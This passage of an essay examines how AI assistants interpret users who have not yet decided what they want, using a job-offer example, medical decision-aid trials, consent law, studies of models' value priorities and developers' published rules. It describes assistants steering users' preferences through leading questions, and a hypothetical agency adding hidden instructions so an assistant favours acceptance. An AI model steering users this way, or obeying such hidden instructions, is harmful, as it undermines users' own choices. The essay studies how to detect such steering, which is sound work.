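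Questions also burden some users more than others. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated users who differed in how often they wanted an assistant to check with them. Ratings of the interaction rose by 7.6% on average when the assistants adapted to such preferences, although language models did the rating.

### When there is no right reading

The rule doesn't work if the user hasn't decided what she wants. Both systems are designed for a user who has a goal from the start, which the assistant has to infer. This is especially clear in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), where a language model plays the user. In one example from the model's instructions, the user has asked about a company's revenue, with the note "Meant: 2019". If the assistant asks which year, the simulated user reads 2019 from the note. The user with the job offer is still deciding, so she has no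 predetermined answer to give.

If nothing about her makes "accept" the correct reading, then *p*, the chance that this reading is wrong, isn't 0.3 or any other number. A developer could redefine *p* as the chance that she will reject the draft, which can be measured. But that chance depends on the draft as well as on her, and a warmer, better-written acceptance would lower it.

Her answer to a question may not help either. Answering "Do you want to accept or negotiate?" takes her a minute, and she may have no view. Dong and colleagues limited their system to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable. A real person with no view can still tick a box, and the assistant would then treat the tick as information about what she already wanted.

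The most serious problem is that the assistant's guesses can look right because people adopt them. Suppose the assistant drafts an acceptance for each of 100 undecided users and 90 send it, so its developer records an error rate of 10%. Suppose also that 70 of the same 100 would have sent a request for more money if the assistant had drafted that instead. At least 60 of them would then have sent either letter. Those 60 had no preference for the assistant to identify, but they count as successes in both cases. If the developer puts the 10% into the rule, 0.1 × 2 minutes is far less than the time a question takes, and the assistant learns not to ask. Relying on corrections doesn't solve this, because people correct a draft when it conflicts with something they already want.

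We could partly repair the rule by making *p* the chance that she is undecided and *C* the harm of settling the matter for her, because the assistant can still be right or wrong about whether she has made up her mind. But *C* can no longer be measured in minutes. It is close to zero for the sign-off of a letter and large for a decision about a job, but I know of no sensible way to say how large.

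Doctors decide whether to ask, recommend or act by considering how much is at stake for the patient and whether she can change course later. They do this without a numerical threshold, and an AI assistant can do the same.

### Four ways to reply to the job offer

The assistant has at least four ways to avoid deciding for the user with the job offer.

| Remedy | What the assistant writes | What it costs her |
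|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Have you decided what you want to tell them?" | One more message before she gets a letter |
| Offer contrasting drafts | One letter that accepts and one that asks for more money | Two letters to read |
| Draft and state the assumption | An acceptance, under the line "I've assumed you want the job on these terms" | One extra line to read |
| Give a reversible first step | A letter that thanks the employer and asks for a few days | A delay, and perhaps looking less keen |

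The question in the first row is better than "Do you want to accept or negotiate?" because an undecided person can answer it truthfully. But if she says no, she still has no letter and no clearer idea of what it should say.

Contrasting drafts suit people who need an example to react to, and two letters make it obvious that there is a choice. But they leave out declining and waiting, and the acceptance will probably be the better letter.

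Stating the assumption takes little effort, and *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary, lists it among OpenAI's guidelines for its models. It works very well for a user who had already decided to decline, because she will spot the mistake at once. An undecided user learns that the assistant made a choice, which the original acceptance letter did not show. But she still has one finished letter in front of her, and she may start to believe the assumption that "you want the job on these terms".

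The request for a few days leaves her the most options. It is still a guess about what she wants, but if she had already decided to accept, she loses only the couple of minutes it takes to get a different letter. The risk is that she keeps putting the decision off. Elwyn and colleagues point out that delaying is itself a decision, and often feels easier at first, so they suggest offering the patient a plan to review it. The assistant could likewise suggest a date for deciding and one thing to find out before then, such as what similar jobs pay.

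For an assistant that only writes drafts, the best reply probably combines the first and last remedies by asking whether she has decided and including a short letter that requests more time in case she hasn't. She can answer briefly if she knows what she wants, and otherwise she has something safe to send. If the assistant can send email, it should wait for her answer before sending even that letter, because the employer may have told her on the phone that the offer ends today.

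## How to tell whether a decision was helped

Suppose the user with the job offer gets her few days, goes over the options with the assistant, and sends the employer a letter asking for more money. She hadn't decided what to do when she first wrote to the assistant, so we can't tell whether it helped by comparing the letter with what she wanted then. If she had wanted to ask for more money from the start, the assistant would clearly have helped, because she got the letter she wanted.

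The employer's answer doesn't settle the matter either, because she could lose the offer and still have made a good decision. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, compare many treatment decisions to bets, which people should judge by the odds, not the result. A patient who chooses surgery for good reasons and then has a rare complication hasn't decided badly. Health outcomes are also a poor test because patients disagree about how much discomfort a longer life is worth.

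### What researchers measure instead

Researchers who test decision aids look at how the patient decided. Sepucha and colleagues consider a decision good when the patient is informed and gets the treatment that fits her goals and preferences. The table shows the usual measures, with a question for the hypothetical patient choosing between home and hospital dialysis.

| Measure | How researchers measure it | With the dialysis patient |
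|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A quiz, usually true-false or multiple choice | "True or false: at home, you can choose your own hours." |
| Accurate risk perception | Ask how likely an outcome is, and check the answer against the evidence | "Out of 100 people on home dialysis, how many get a serious infection each year?" |
| Decisional conflict | Ask how far she agrees with statements about feeling informed, supported and clear | "It is clear which benefits and harms matter most to me." |
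| Value concordance | Compare what she says matters to her with what she chooses | She rates free time above security, so home dialysis counts as a match |
| Regret | Ask after the decision how far she agrees with statements about it | "I regret the choice that was made." |
| Stability | Ask her to reconsider later | "Would you choose the same treatment today?" |

Knowledge and risk perception are the most solid of these measures, because their questions have right answers. Decisional conflict is a feeling, and a patient can feel clear about a treatment she has misunderstood. Measuring it may still be useful for studying people who haven't made up their minds. *Effectiveness of decision aids for female BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers*, a review of aids for women with a high inherited risk of cancer, describes a 2009 trial by Schwartz and colleagues in which an aid reduced decisional conflict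 among women who were undecided at the start but had no significant effect on women who had already decided. The women who had already decided may have started with less conflict.

A decision aid can also do well on one measure and not on another. *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy* tested decision aids and clinician training with patients who were considering an implanted heart pump. Patients' knowledge improved, as did the match between their values and their choices, but decisional conflict and regret did not differ significantly, so a study that measured only conflict and regret would have missed the improvements.

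Value concordance is the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide which choice fits which values. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, people imagined choosing between surgery and a form of radiotherapy. For some groups, the researchers inferred which treatment a person ought to prefer from the feature she had ranked first, or from her second-ranked feature if the first was a high chance of survival. They devised this rule after collecting the data. It ignores all lower-ranked features, so a patient with one strong reason for surgery and three slightly weaker ones for radiotherapy would count as inconsistent if she chose radiotherapy.

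Some trials don't check whether the choice matches the patient's values. Sepucha and colleagues found that only 13 of 86 trials had measured value concordance, and six of those used versions of a combined score. A patient typically passed if she knew enough, felt clear about her values and had a definite intention. The violinist could pass even if she knew that a drug numbs the fingertips, felt sure that her fingertips matter most, and firmly intended to take the drug anyway.

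Newer trials are not much better. *Are We Improving?* (Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) looked at 49 of them and found that 36 measured knowledge but only 12 measured value concordance. Only one of the 12 concordance measures had any evidence of validity.

### What 209 trials found

The main summary of this research is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials. The latest version, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

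| Outcome | With a decision aid | Trials (people) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 (25,492) | High |
| Accurate risk perception | 1.94 times as many people | 25 (7,796) | High |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower | 58 (12,104) | High |
| Feeling unclear about values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower | 55 (11,880) | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% fewer people | 21 (4,348) | High |
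| Informed choices that match values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 (9,377) | Moderate |
| Regret, out of 100 | No significant difference (1.2 points lower) | 22 (3,707) | High |

Decision aids clearly help people learn about their options. A gain of 11.9 points means two or three more right answers on a 20-question quiz. The aids also add little time to consultations. When doctor and patient used the aid together, consultations were 1.5 minutes longer. When the patient used it beforehand, there was no increase on average, though only five small trials tested use beforehand.

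How much difference "1.75 times as many" makes for value concordance depends on the starting point. If 40 people in 100 would have made an informed choice that matched their values, an aid would raise that to 70. In one trial described in *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making*, 92.7% of the comparison group chose consistently with their values, which left little room for improvement, and 94.2% did so with the aid. Cochrane's summary for the public, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, explains that certainty about this outcome is only moderate because so few of the trials supplied results. The combined score is another reason for caution, since six of the eight trials behind the equivalent result in the 2011 version of the review used it, according to Sepucha and colleagues.

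The lack of a difference in regret suggests that thinking harder about a decision doesn't leave people unhappier with it. It is much weaker evidence about whether the extra thought helped, because people tend to grow fonder of whatever they chose.

### How value concordance can stay at 100%

Suppose 100 people are choosing between home and hospital dialysis. When asked a neutral question about what matters to them, 50 say free time and lean towards home, and 50 say security and lean towards hospital. All of them choose accordingly, so value concordance is 100%.

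Now suppose the question in the decision aid is instead "How would you feel about giving up three days a week to the hospital's timetable?" Twenty people who would have put security first now say that free time matters most, and they choose home dialysis, so the split is 70 to 30. Everyone's choice still matches what they say they value, so value concordance is still 100%.

The measure compares a person's choice with her stated values, and the question changed both together. This problem is wider than the circularity Witteman and colleagues noticed in programs that show people which option fits their ratings, because it arose even though no program told these 20 people what to choose. Any helper who influences what people say they care about can get a perfect score this way.

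Most of the other measures would miss it too. The question contained no false information, so knowledge and risk perception would stay the same. Decisional conflict might even fall, because a vivid reason makes a decision feel easier. Regret may not rise if the 20 come to like their treatment. Stability could reveal the problem if some of the 20 changed their minds a week later, but not if the new priority lasted.

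Or perhaps the question helped. These 20 people may have been so worried about safety that they forgot how much they would hate the timetable. Suppose a fairer aid had asked everyone to describe an ordinary week, and the same 20 had realised how much of it they would lose. The split would again be 70 to 30, with the same scores on every measure.

### Comparing aided with unaided choices

Allen and colleagues suggest that when a language model helps patients with consent, researchers could look for steering by comparing the treatments people choose with and without its help. In the dialysis case, this comparison reveals the steering that value concordance missed, because 70 people choose home dialysis with the leading question and 50 without it.

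The difficulty is that good help should change decisions too. Patients who understand their options better will sometimes choose differently. The drop in prostate operations in Denver and Seattle, for example, could not show on its own whether the decision aid had informed the men or put them off surgery. Finding no difference doesn't prove much either. If one leading question moved 20 people from hospital to home and another moved 20 from home to hospital, the split would still be 50 to 50, although 40 people had changed their choice.

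Allen and colleagues list some patterns they would expect from effective help, including patients questioning initial recommendations more and more often choosing complex treatments that take detailed understanding. The second pattern is a risky sign of success. Home dialysis is probably the more complicated option for the patient, so the leading question would produce this pattern too.

They also propose five measures of whether a decision is authentic:

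- **Value-choice alignment:** does the decision fit values the patient expressed earlier?
- **Stability:** does she stick to it when she reconsiders?
- **Information retention:** does she understand the key facts, both straight away and after a delay?
- **Process satisfaction:** does she feel that the decision was hers?
- **Rationale articulation:** can she explain it in terms of her own values?

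The first of these is better than ordinary value concordance because it uses earlier values. If the researchers had recorded everyone's values before the leading question, the 20 people who moved would no longer match their recorded values, and the score would fall to 80%. But the score would also fall to 80% if those people had moved because they learned something important. And a patient with an unformed preference may have no earlier values to record, or may make some up when asked.

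The 20 people would probably do well on the other measures. They know the facts and feel that they chose freely. They can also give a good reason for their choice, such as "I chose home because my free time matters most to me," although they got that reason from the question.

Allen and colleagues also want developers to check how the system frames information, which follow-up questions it asks, and whether its wording or the order of options favours one treatment. This is the most promising part of their proposal for the dialysis case, because anyone who read the aid's question about the hospital's timetable would notice that there was no matching question about being alone at home when the machine fails.

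### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran start from the same problem. If a system only has to satisfy the preferences people express, it can succeed by changing what they want. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, is that a system should improve people's wellbeing within limits on how it may change their preferences and beliefs. Their five criteria are theoretical, and they haven't tested them on people.

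| Criterion | What it requires | In the dialysis case |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | A person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values mostly support each other | Met, because values and choices moved together |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back, she would not prefer an alternative that was readily available | Probably met, because the 20 look back with their new values |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences do not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone | Shows a shift, but the verdict depends on the limit |
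| Epistemic integrity | The system does not add to factual errors that affect her preferences | Met, because the question said nothing false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain her preferences are, the more the system protects her future options | Doubtful, because both treatments remain available but the question narrows her thinking |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as value concordance. Kanwal and Tran judge the whole course of events by the preferences a person holds at the end, which the system may have changed.

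Bounded influence works better because it uses an outside comparison. At each point in time, *t*, the size of the shift is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average preference with the system, average preference under the baseline)

where *d* is a measure of distance and the baseline is whatever would have happened otherwise. No single Δ may exceed a maximum, and the sum of all of them must stay within a total budget. Kanwal and Tran write this for one person, averaging over the ways her conversations could go, but it also works for a group. Score each dialysis patient 1 if she puts free time first and 0 if she puts security first. The average is 0.5 with the neutral question and 0.7 with the leading one, so Δ is 0.2. If the shift lasts through five weekly checks, it uses up 1.0 of the budget.

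Kanwal and Tran don't set limits, so somebody still has to decide whether 0.2 is too much. They don't fix the baseline either, but suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. The choice of baseline affects the size of the measured shift. Suppose the baseline is a clinic whose doctor favours hospital dialysis, where only 30 people in 100 put free time first. Then the neutral question produces a shift of 0.2, and the leading question produces a shift of 0.4.

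The formula also compares averages, so it would give 0 if 20 people moved in each direction. It applies the comparison of aided and unaided choices to preferences over time, and it can't separate help from steering for the same reason. Epistemic integrity can sometimes distinguish the two. If the 20 people had wrongly believed that home dialysis also ran to a fixed timetable, and the aid corrected them, that would count in the aid's favour. But this criterion can't distinguish the leading question from the request to describe an ordinary week, since neither gives anyone a new fact.

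### Ratings and completed tasks

Developers often judge assistants by how users rate them or by whether they complete the task. Neither is much use for unformed preferences.

Ratings can fail to reflect both real help and steering. *Decision aids for patients facing health treatment or screening decisions*, an early review of the trials, found that aids improved people's knowledge but changed their satisfaction with the decision by only 0.6 points out of 100. In Pieterse's experiment, a doctor's favourable remark changed viewers' preferences, but the ratings did not reflect this. An assistant could therefore become more helpful or more manipulative while its ratings stayed the same.

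Task completion has the same flaw as value concordance, because the assistant completes the task whichever letter the user sends. CoShop avoided this only by giving each simulated user a fixed target.

A better measure for the job offer would be a short quiz. The developer could ask the user, after she has sent her letter, "What else could you have replied?" Someone who received only a finished acceptance may struggle to answer, however pleased she is with it. Medical researchers have neglected this too. Sepucha and colleagues found that only 13 of 86 trials assessed whether an aid had helped people realise there was a decision to make, and none reported the results separately.

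### A trial that could separate help from steering

Comparing people who use an assistant with people who don't measures good and bad influence together. Researchers could partly separate the two by also varying things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two questions.

The trial would recruit people with real job offers and first ask whether they had decided how to reply, without asking what they wanted. One group would get general information about replying to offers. The others would use an assistant that gave everyone the same facts, but the researchers would randomise two features of the conversation:

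- **Order:** the assistant asks first either "What would you do with a higher salary?" or "How would you feel if they withdrew the offer?", and then asks the other question.
- **Framing:** it says either that asking could get the user a higher salary, or that accepting now could leave her with a lower one.

Suppose 50% of people with only general information ask for more money. Among those who use the assistant, 70% ask when the question about salary comes first, and 40% ask when the question about losing the offer comes first. Then at least 30 people in 100 would reply differently depending on the order of the questions. Since the order gives them no reason to prefer either reply, this is good evidence of steering. A trial that tested only the version with the salary question first would have found a rise of 20 points, and the assistant's developers might have interpreted this as help.

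If the figure were 65% with either order and either framing, and users also knew more about their options, it would be more reasonable to think the assistant had helped. It still wouldn't be certain, because an enthusiastic tone in every version could have produced the same rise, and the trial can detect steering only through the features it varies.

The researchers should ask a random half of the participants beforehand what matters to them, because being asked might itself lead people to form a preference. If the order affected that half less, asking people early would be a simple protection. The researchers should also report results separately for people who were undecided at the start. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing 50% from 60% takes nearly 400 people in each group, so the trial would be large by academic standards but small for a company with millions of users.

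Before each user sends a letter, the assistant could show her the version of the conversation she didn't get and ask whether she wants to change her reply. If the two groups' replies then became similar, the order of the questions had caused a mistake that people could correct once they saw it. If the replies still differed, many users had probably formed a preference that depended on which question came first, and no measure could determine which letter was right for them. The developer could still change the conversation until the order stopped mattering, as Ubel and colleagues did with the tamoxifen aid.

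## Who answers for the interpretation: duties and safeguards in medicine and for assistants

If a trial like this showed that an assistant was steering people, its developer would decide what to do. A hospital that learned the same about one of its surgeons would have less choice, because patients could sue and a regulator could investigate. Doctors have a lot of power to interpret what patients want, but institutions can punish them for misusing it.

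### What restrains a doctor

American courts often treat doctors as fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to put their patients' interests ahead of their own. The duty covers doctors' financial interests as well as treatment. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), John Moore sued the doctor who had treated his leukaemia, because the doctor had used Moore's cells to develop a valuable cell line without telling him. The California Supreme Court held that doctors who ask for consent must disclose any research or financial interest that may affect their medical judgement.

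Doctors also need a licence, which a regulator can suspend or take away. Licensing keeps out people without training and gives patients somewhere to complain, but it does little to ensure that doctors interpret patients' wishes correctly. A surgeon who never mentions lumpectomy may operate well, and his patients are unlikely to complain about missing an option they have never heard of.

Consent law deals with interpretation more directly. *Canterbury v. Spence* was one of the three American rulings that favoured patients in 1972. Jerry Canterbury became paralysed after back surgery at 19. His surgeon had not told him that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant. But to win damages, a patient also had to show that a reasonable person who knew of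 the risk would have refused the treatment.

The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was expecting a large baby. When the mother has diabetes, there is a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not usually mention this risk because she thought most women would then ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interest. Montgomery's son was born with severe disabilities. The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would.

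Montgomery had said she was worried about the baby's size, but she had not asked about this specific risk, and the lower courts held that against her. The Supreme Court thought it unrealistic to expect questions from a patient who may not know there is anything to ask. For the same reason, the user with the job offer doesn't ask what else she could reply.

The original IPDAS checklist asked each decision aid to report who had funded it and whether its authors or their employers stood to gain or lose from patients' choices, and IPDAS 5.0 still covers funding. A patient who reads that a maker of dialysis machines paid for a leaflet has a reason to be careful, but she can't tell which sentences, if any, the money affected.

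All this restrains doctors only partly. Twenty years after *Canterbury*, the surgeon in Rapid City was still performing mastectomies almost exclusively. Courts usually act after an injury, and a woman who was content with her mastectomy had nothing to sue over, even if she would have chosen the other operation.

### What an assistant lacks

In medicine, the work is often divided among different people. Developers write the decision aid, and a doctor discusses it with the patient, who signs a form before a surgeon operates. Each stage gives somebody a chance to notice a mistake. A single assistant can list the options, advise the user and send a letter for her within a minute. If it misunderstands her at the start, the same misunderstanding can affect all three steps. This is one of the most serious differences from medicine, and improving each stage separately won't fix it. Having a second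 model check the work might help, as long as it doesn't misread the request in the same way.

The lack of a consent step is just as serious when an assistant can act for the user. Consent to treatment is specific, so a surgeon with permission to take a breast biopsy can't remove the breast. A user who connects an assistant to her email may give one broad permission that covers every email it sends afterwards. If the assistant only writes drafts, she still has to press "send", but this is weak consent because she may approve the wording without noticing the decision it contains.

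Conflicts of interest are less distinctive to assistants, since medicine has many too. A developer usually has nothing to gain from whether the user takes this job, though it may profit if she keeps coming back, which could favour replies that please her. The problem is worse when another business supplies the assistant. For example, a recruitment agency that earns a fee each time a candidate accepts an offer could add a single line of hidden instructions to make the assistant on its website favour acceptance.

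*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily this can happen. The researchers described to GPT-4 a 14-year-old boy who was short for no known medical reason and whose family might want growth hormone. They told it to respond as his doctor, as an insurance company and as his parents, and its assessment of the risks and benefits changed with the role. Under *Moore*, a doctor with a financial stake would have to disclose it, but a candidate on the agency's website might never learn about the instructions.

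A model's habits also affect far more people than a doctor's. If a doctor's way of describing treatments changes one decision in a hundred, it affects 10 of her thousand patients. The same habit in an assistant affects 10,000 of a million users, all in the same direction. Of all these differences, this one could have the largest effect on society, even if no single user would notice it. A model's habits can also come from very few people. According to Yu and colleagues, an early OpenAI model called InstructGPT learned from the judgements of about 40 contractors.

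Developers can test a decision aid in advance, but nobody can test every reply an assistant will give. This is probably the least important difference, because a developer can instead test how the assistant generally responds.

### What an assistant has that a doctor lacks

Assistants have more time than doctors. The Emanuels worried that a hurried doctor would impose his own values while claiming to describe the patient's. An assistant has no other patients waiting, and a user can repeat a question at any hour without embarrassment. In Cao, Ji and colleagues' *More than Decision Support* (2026), 25 patients kept diaries for four weeks about using language models alongside their medical care. They used the models to understand medical terms, to prepare for conversations with clinicians, and for company. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the patients made better decisions.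 Longer conversations also give an assistant more opportunities to influence people.

The assistant's clearest advantage over a doctor is that it is easier to test. A researcher can give a model the same case ten times, then change one sentence and repeat the test ten more times. A doctor would remember the case and guess what the researcher was looking for. If researchers find a problem, the developer may be able to correct it for every user at once, whereas someone trying to change how surgeons describe mastectomy has to persuade them one at a time.

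Conversations with an assistant leave a complete record, whereas a patient's notes seldom include the doctor's exact words. Toerien and her colleagues therefore had to record 223 consultations to learn how neurologists ask about preferences, while Sharma and colleagues could examine 1.5 million assistant conversations from a single week. But the developer usually holds these records, and they contain private details, so an outside investigator may find it harder to study an assistant than a willing doctor.

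### Measuring the values behind medical advice

Researchers can use repeatable tests to estimate what a model favours when values conflict. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) did this with 50 medical dilemmas in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* In each, a doctor had to choose between two reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against her will or letting her go.

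A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. The researchers labelled how each recommendation affected four values from medical ethics:

- **Autonomy:** respecting the patient's wishes
- **Beneficence:** acting in her best interest
- **Nonmaleficence:** avoiding foreseeable harm
- **Justice:** balancing individual and public goods fairly

A recommendation scored +1 if it promoted a value, −1 if it violated it and 0 if it did neither. Twelve models then answered every case ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each case once, all without seeing the labels.

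To infer what each model or physician favoured, the researchers fitted this equation:

log-odds of choosing the first option = *w*<sub>A</sub>Δ<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>Δ<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>N</sub>Δ<sub>N</sub> + *w*<sub>J</sub>Δ<sub>J</sub>

Each Δ is the first option's score on a value minus the second option's. Each *w* is the weight that best explains the choices across all 50 cases. The researchers then converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

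Each model's repeated answers were far more consistent than the answers of different physicians. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. A patient who asks a second doctor about a close decision may hear the other view, but will seldom hear it by asking the same model again. The models usually discussed considerations on both sides before choosing, so a reader could easily mistake their advice for a balanced account of a question that had divided doctors.

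Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range found among the physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of 6.1% to 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group.

The conversion into shares magnifies differences, which makes that gap look enormous. Suppose a model faces a case where one option promotes autonomy, the other promotes nonmaleficence, and nothing else differs. If its weight for autonomy is 0.5 higher than its weight for nonmaleficence, it will choose the first option about 62% of the time. After the conversion, though, its share for autonomy is nearly seven times its share for nonmaleficence. The shares are useful for comparing models with physicians, but a share of 6.1% doesn't mean that a model respected patients' wishes in only 6.1% of cases.

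The labels are also uncertain. When other physicians labelled the cases again, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time on average. With the new labels, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained furthest from the physicians, but the top-ranked value changed for half of the 12 models. The evidence that these models differ from the physicians is therefore stronger than the evidence about which value they neglect.

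Chandak and colleagues also reversed the value-related details of each case and tested three models again. The models changed their recommendation 23% of the time, compared with 3% when given the same case twice. The researchers take this as a sign that the models respond to values. But the recommendation stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the tests, which fits Basu's finding that a patient's stated values changed models' recommendations only modestly. In some cases, the medical facts may have justified the same advice either way.

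The study's main limitation for understanding unformed preferences is that every case states what the patient or her representative wants. A model could score well on autonomy by deferring to these known wishes and still decide for a patient who hadn't made up her mind. The comparison group was mainly physicians from academic medical centres, and the study had no patient panel. OpenAI funded part of the research, though its model was among the outliers. The results apply only to the model versions tested.

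### Growth before connection

Medical dilemmas differ from everyday ones, such as whether to accept a job offer. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 5,728 everyday dilemmas from four Reddit forums, including 1,760 from a career advice forum. Each post had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town.

The researchers used GPT-4o to name the main value behind each option, then grouped the 2,288 values into four categories: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. Two of the researchers checked 800 of GPT-4o's answers and accepted 92%. The team then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose an option in every dilemma.

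Each value's score is its average win rate against the other three. If a model chose growth over connection in 60% of the dilemmas between them, over security in 55% and over achievement in 50%, growth would score 55%.

All three models preferred growth to both connection and security, and all three ranked connection last overall. Growth and achievement were too close to separate. The preference for growth over connection was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and forum. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so order can't explain the pattern.

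This doesn't yet show that the models are biased, because the study didn't compare them with people answering the same questions. Someone who asks strangers whether to end a friendship often has a good reason to end it, so the option that preserves the connection could be the worse one in many posts, and a sensible friend might also advise leaving. The study also assigned only one value to each option, although a person may move to a city both for work and to be near her sister.

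Still, the result is consistent with *Deflecting the Value Compass*, which found that conversations with assistants temporarily increased the importance people gave to achievement and status. That study measured effects on people rather than models' choices, and it used different versions and methods. Together, the two results make it reasonable for developers to test for a tilt towards personal advancement. The most common conflict in the career forum was between stability and growth, which may be what the user with the job offer is trying to resolve.

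### Labels that disclose a model's values

Medicine usually responds to a hidden interest by disclosing it, and some researchers want to do the same for the values embedded in healthcare AI tools. A group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School proposed "Values In the Model" labels in 2026, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* Kohane is also one of Chandak's co-authors.

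The labels would work a little like nutrition labels on food. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* illustrates the plan with the example of a 60-year-old man who has back pain. A system set up for a hospital that earns money on each scan recommends an MRI, while an insurer's system recommends waiting and physiotherapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation, so the patient can't detect the interest behind it by checking whether it is medically sound.

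To make a label, researchers would test each system on a large library of cases where values conflict. Clinicians, patients, insurers and others would answer the same cases. The label could show, for example, that a system usually agrees with most insurers and disagrees with most patients. It would also include the developer's account of any viewpoint built into the system. Researchers would have to update the test cases from time to time, because developers may end up training new models on them. A separate log would record how the system behaves with real patients.

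Labels would help a hospital choose between systems, and researchers or journalists could use them to pressure developers. They would be less useful to a patient making a decision, because she might read that a system "tends towards aggressive treatment" and not know how to adjust the system's advice about her own heart. One label per model may also be too simple, since Basu found that GPT-5.2 was more aggressive in his heart case than in his cancer case. The scheme would also need someone to run it, and Basu reports that the group behind the proposal concluded that no existing organisation had the necessary combination of expertise.

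An older proposal was to change the advice itself. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the ethicist Rosalind McDougall warned that fixed and hidden values in systems like IBM's Watson for Oncology could bring back paternalism. She called for "value-flexible" AI that responds to each patient's goals. Today's language models are much more flexible than Watson, but a label would still be useful because their defaults matter most when a patient hasn't stated any goals.

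### The rules developers write for their models

General-purpose assistants have no equivalent of medical consent law written for them, but their developers publish their own rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

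Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the goals behind them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new section on context explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform how a model understands what people intend. This guidance helps when a user knows what she wants but has said it badly. It helps less with the job offer, because context can't reveal a decision she hasn't made.

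OpenAI's value of human agency suits an undecided user better than faithfulness does. OpenAI describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to the purpose of a decision aid. An acceptance letter could look faithful to the request "help me reply to this" without helping the user choose. When faithfulness and agency call for different replies, an assistant should give more weight to agency if the user seems undecided and the choice matters.

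Anthropic's advice about asking is most specific for long tasks that Claude carries out alone. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. It should be especially careful before doing anything destructive. The short letter asking for a few more days follows the same idea. A surgeon has to be stricter because she can't start an operation and ask for consent halfway through.

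A patient's consent isn't legally valid if someone else's pressure has overborne her will. Anthropic goes further for Claude, ruling out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason. It adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This test resembles asking whether an influence would still work if the helper explained it, but it can catch only influence that the model recognises. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an early 2025 version, told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". That rule has a similar limit, because an assistant could shift people's priorities without having an agenda.

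Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rule is stricter than the IPDAS standard for decision aids, which calls only for disclosure. Claude may consider legal, financial or reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause Anthropic, but otherwise it should give the company's interests no special weight when it advises people. Compliance with this rule is harder to check, because users can't see how much weight Claude gives Anthropic's interests, whereas readers can see whether a leaflet names its funder.

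Some of the rules for assistants have no real counterpart in medicine. Both companies rank who can instruct a model. The developer sets the limits, a business building on the model can give instructions within them, and the user directs the work within what remains. A hospital can restrict what its doctors offer, but each doctor still owes a personal duty to the patient and can lose her licence for breaking it. Anthropic tries to provide some of this protection by letting businesses limit how Claude helps users but not turn it against users' basic interests. The recruitment agency could therefore restrict its assistant to questions about jobs, but an instruction to hide the option of negotiating would be hard to justify.

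Anthropic also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI, even over its broader ethical judgement. Doctors don't have to accept correction on those terms, and are expected to refuse an employer's instruction that would harm a patient. The rule exists because training might give a model mistaken values without the model or its developer noticing. The rule protects people's ability to correct a model, but it helps the user with the job offer only if somebody notices the problem with her letter.

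### Who checks the rules

Unlike a doctor bound by *Montgomery*, a developer can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit its constitution, so a user may not know whether the constitution covers the system she is using.

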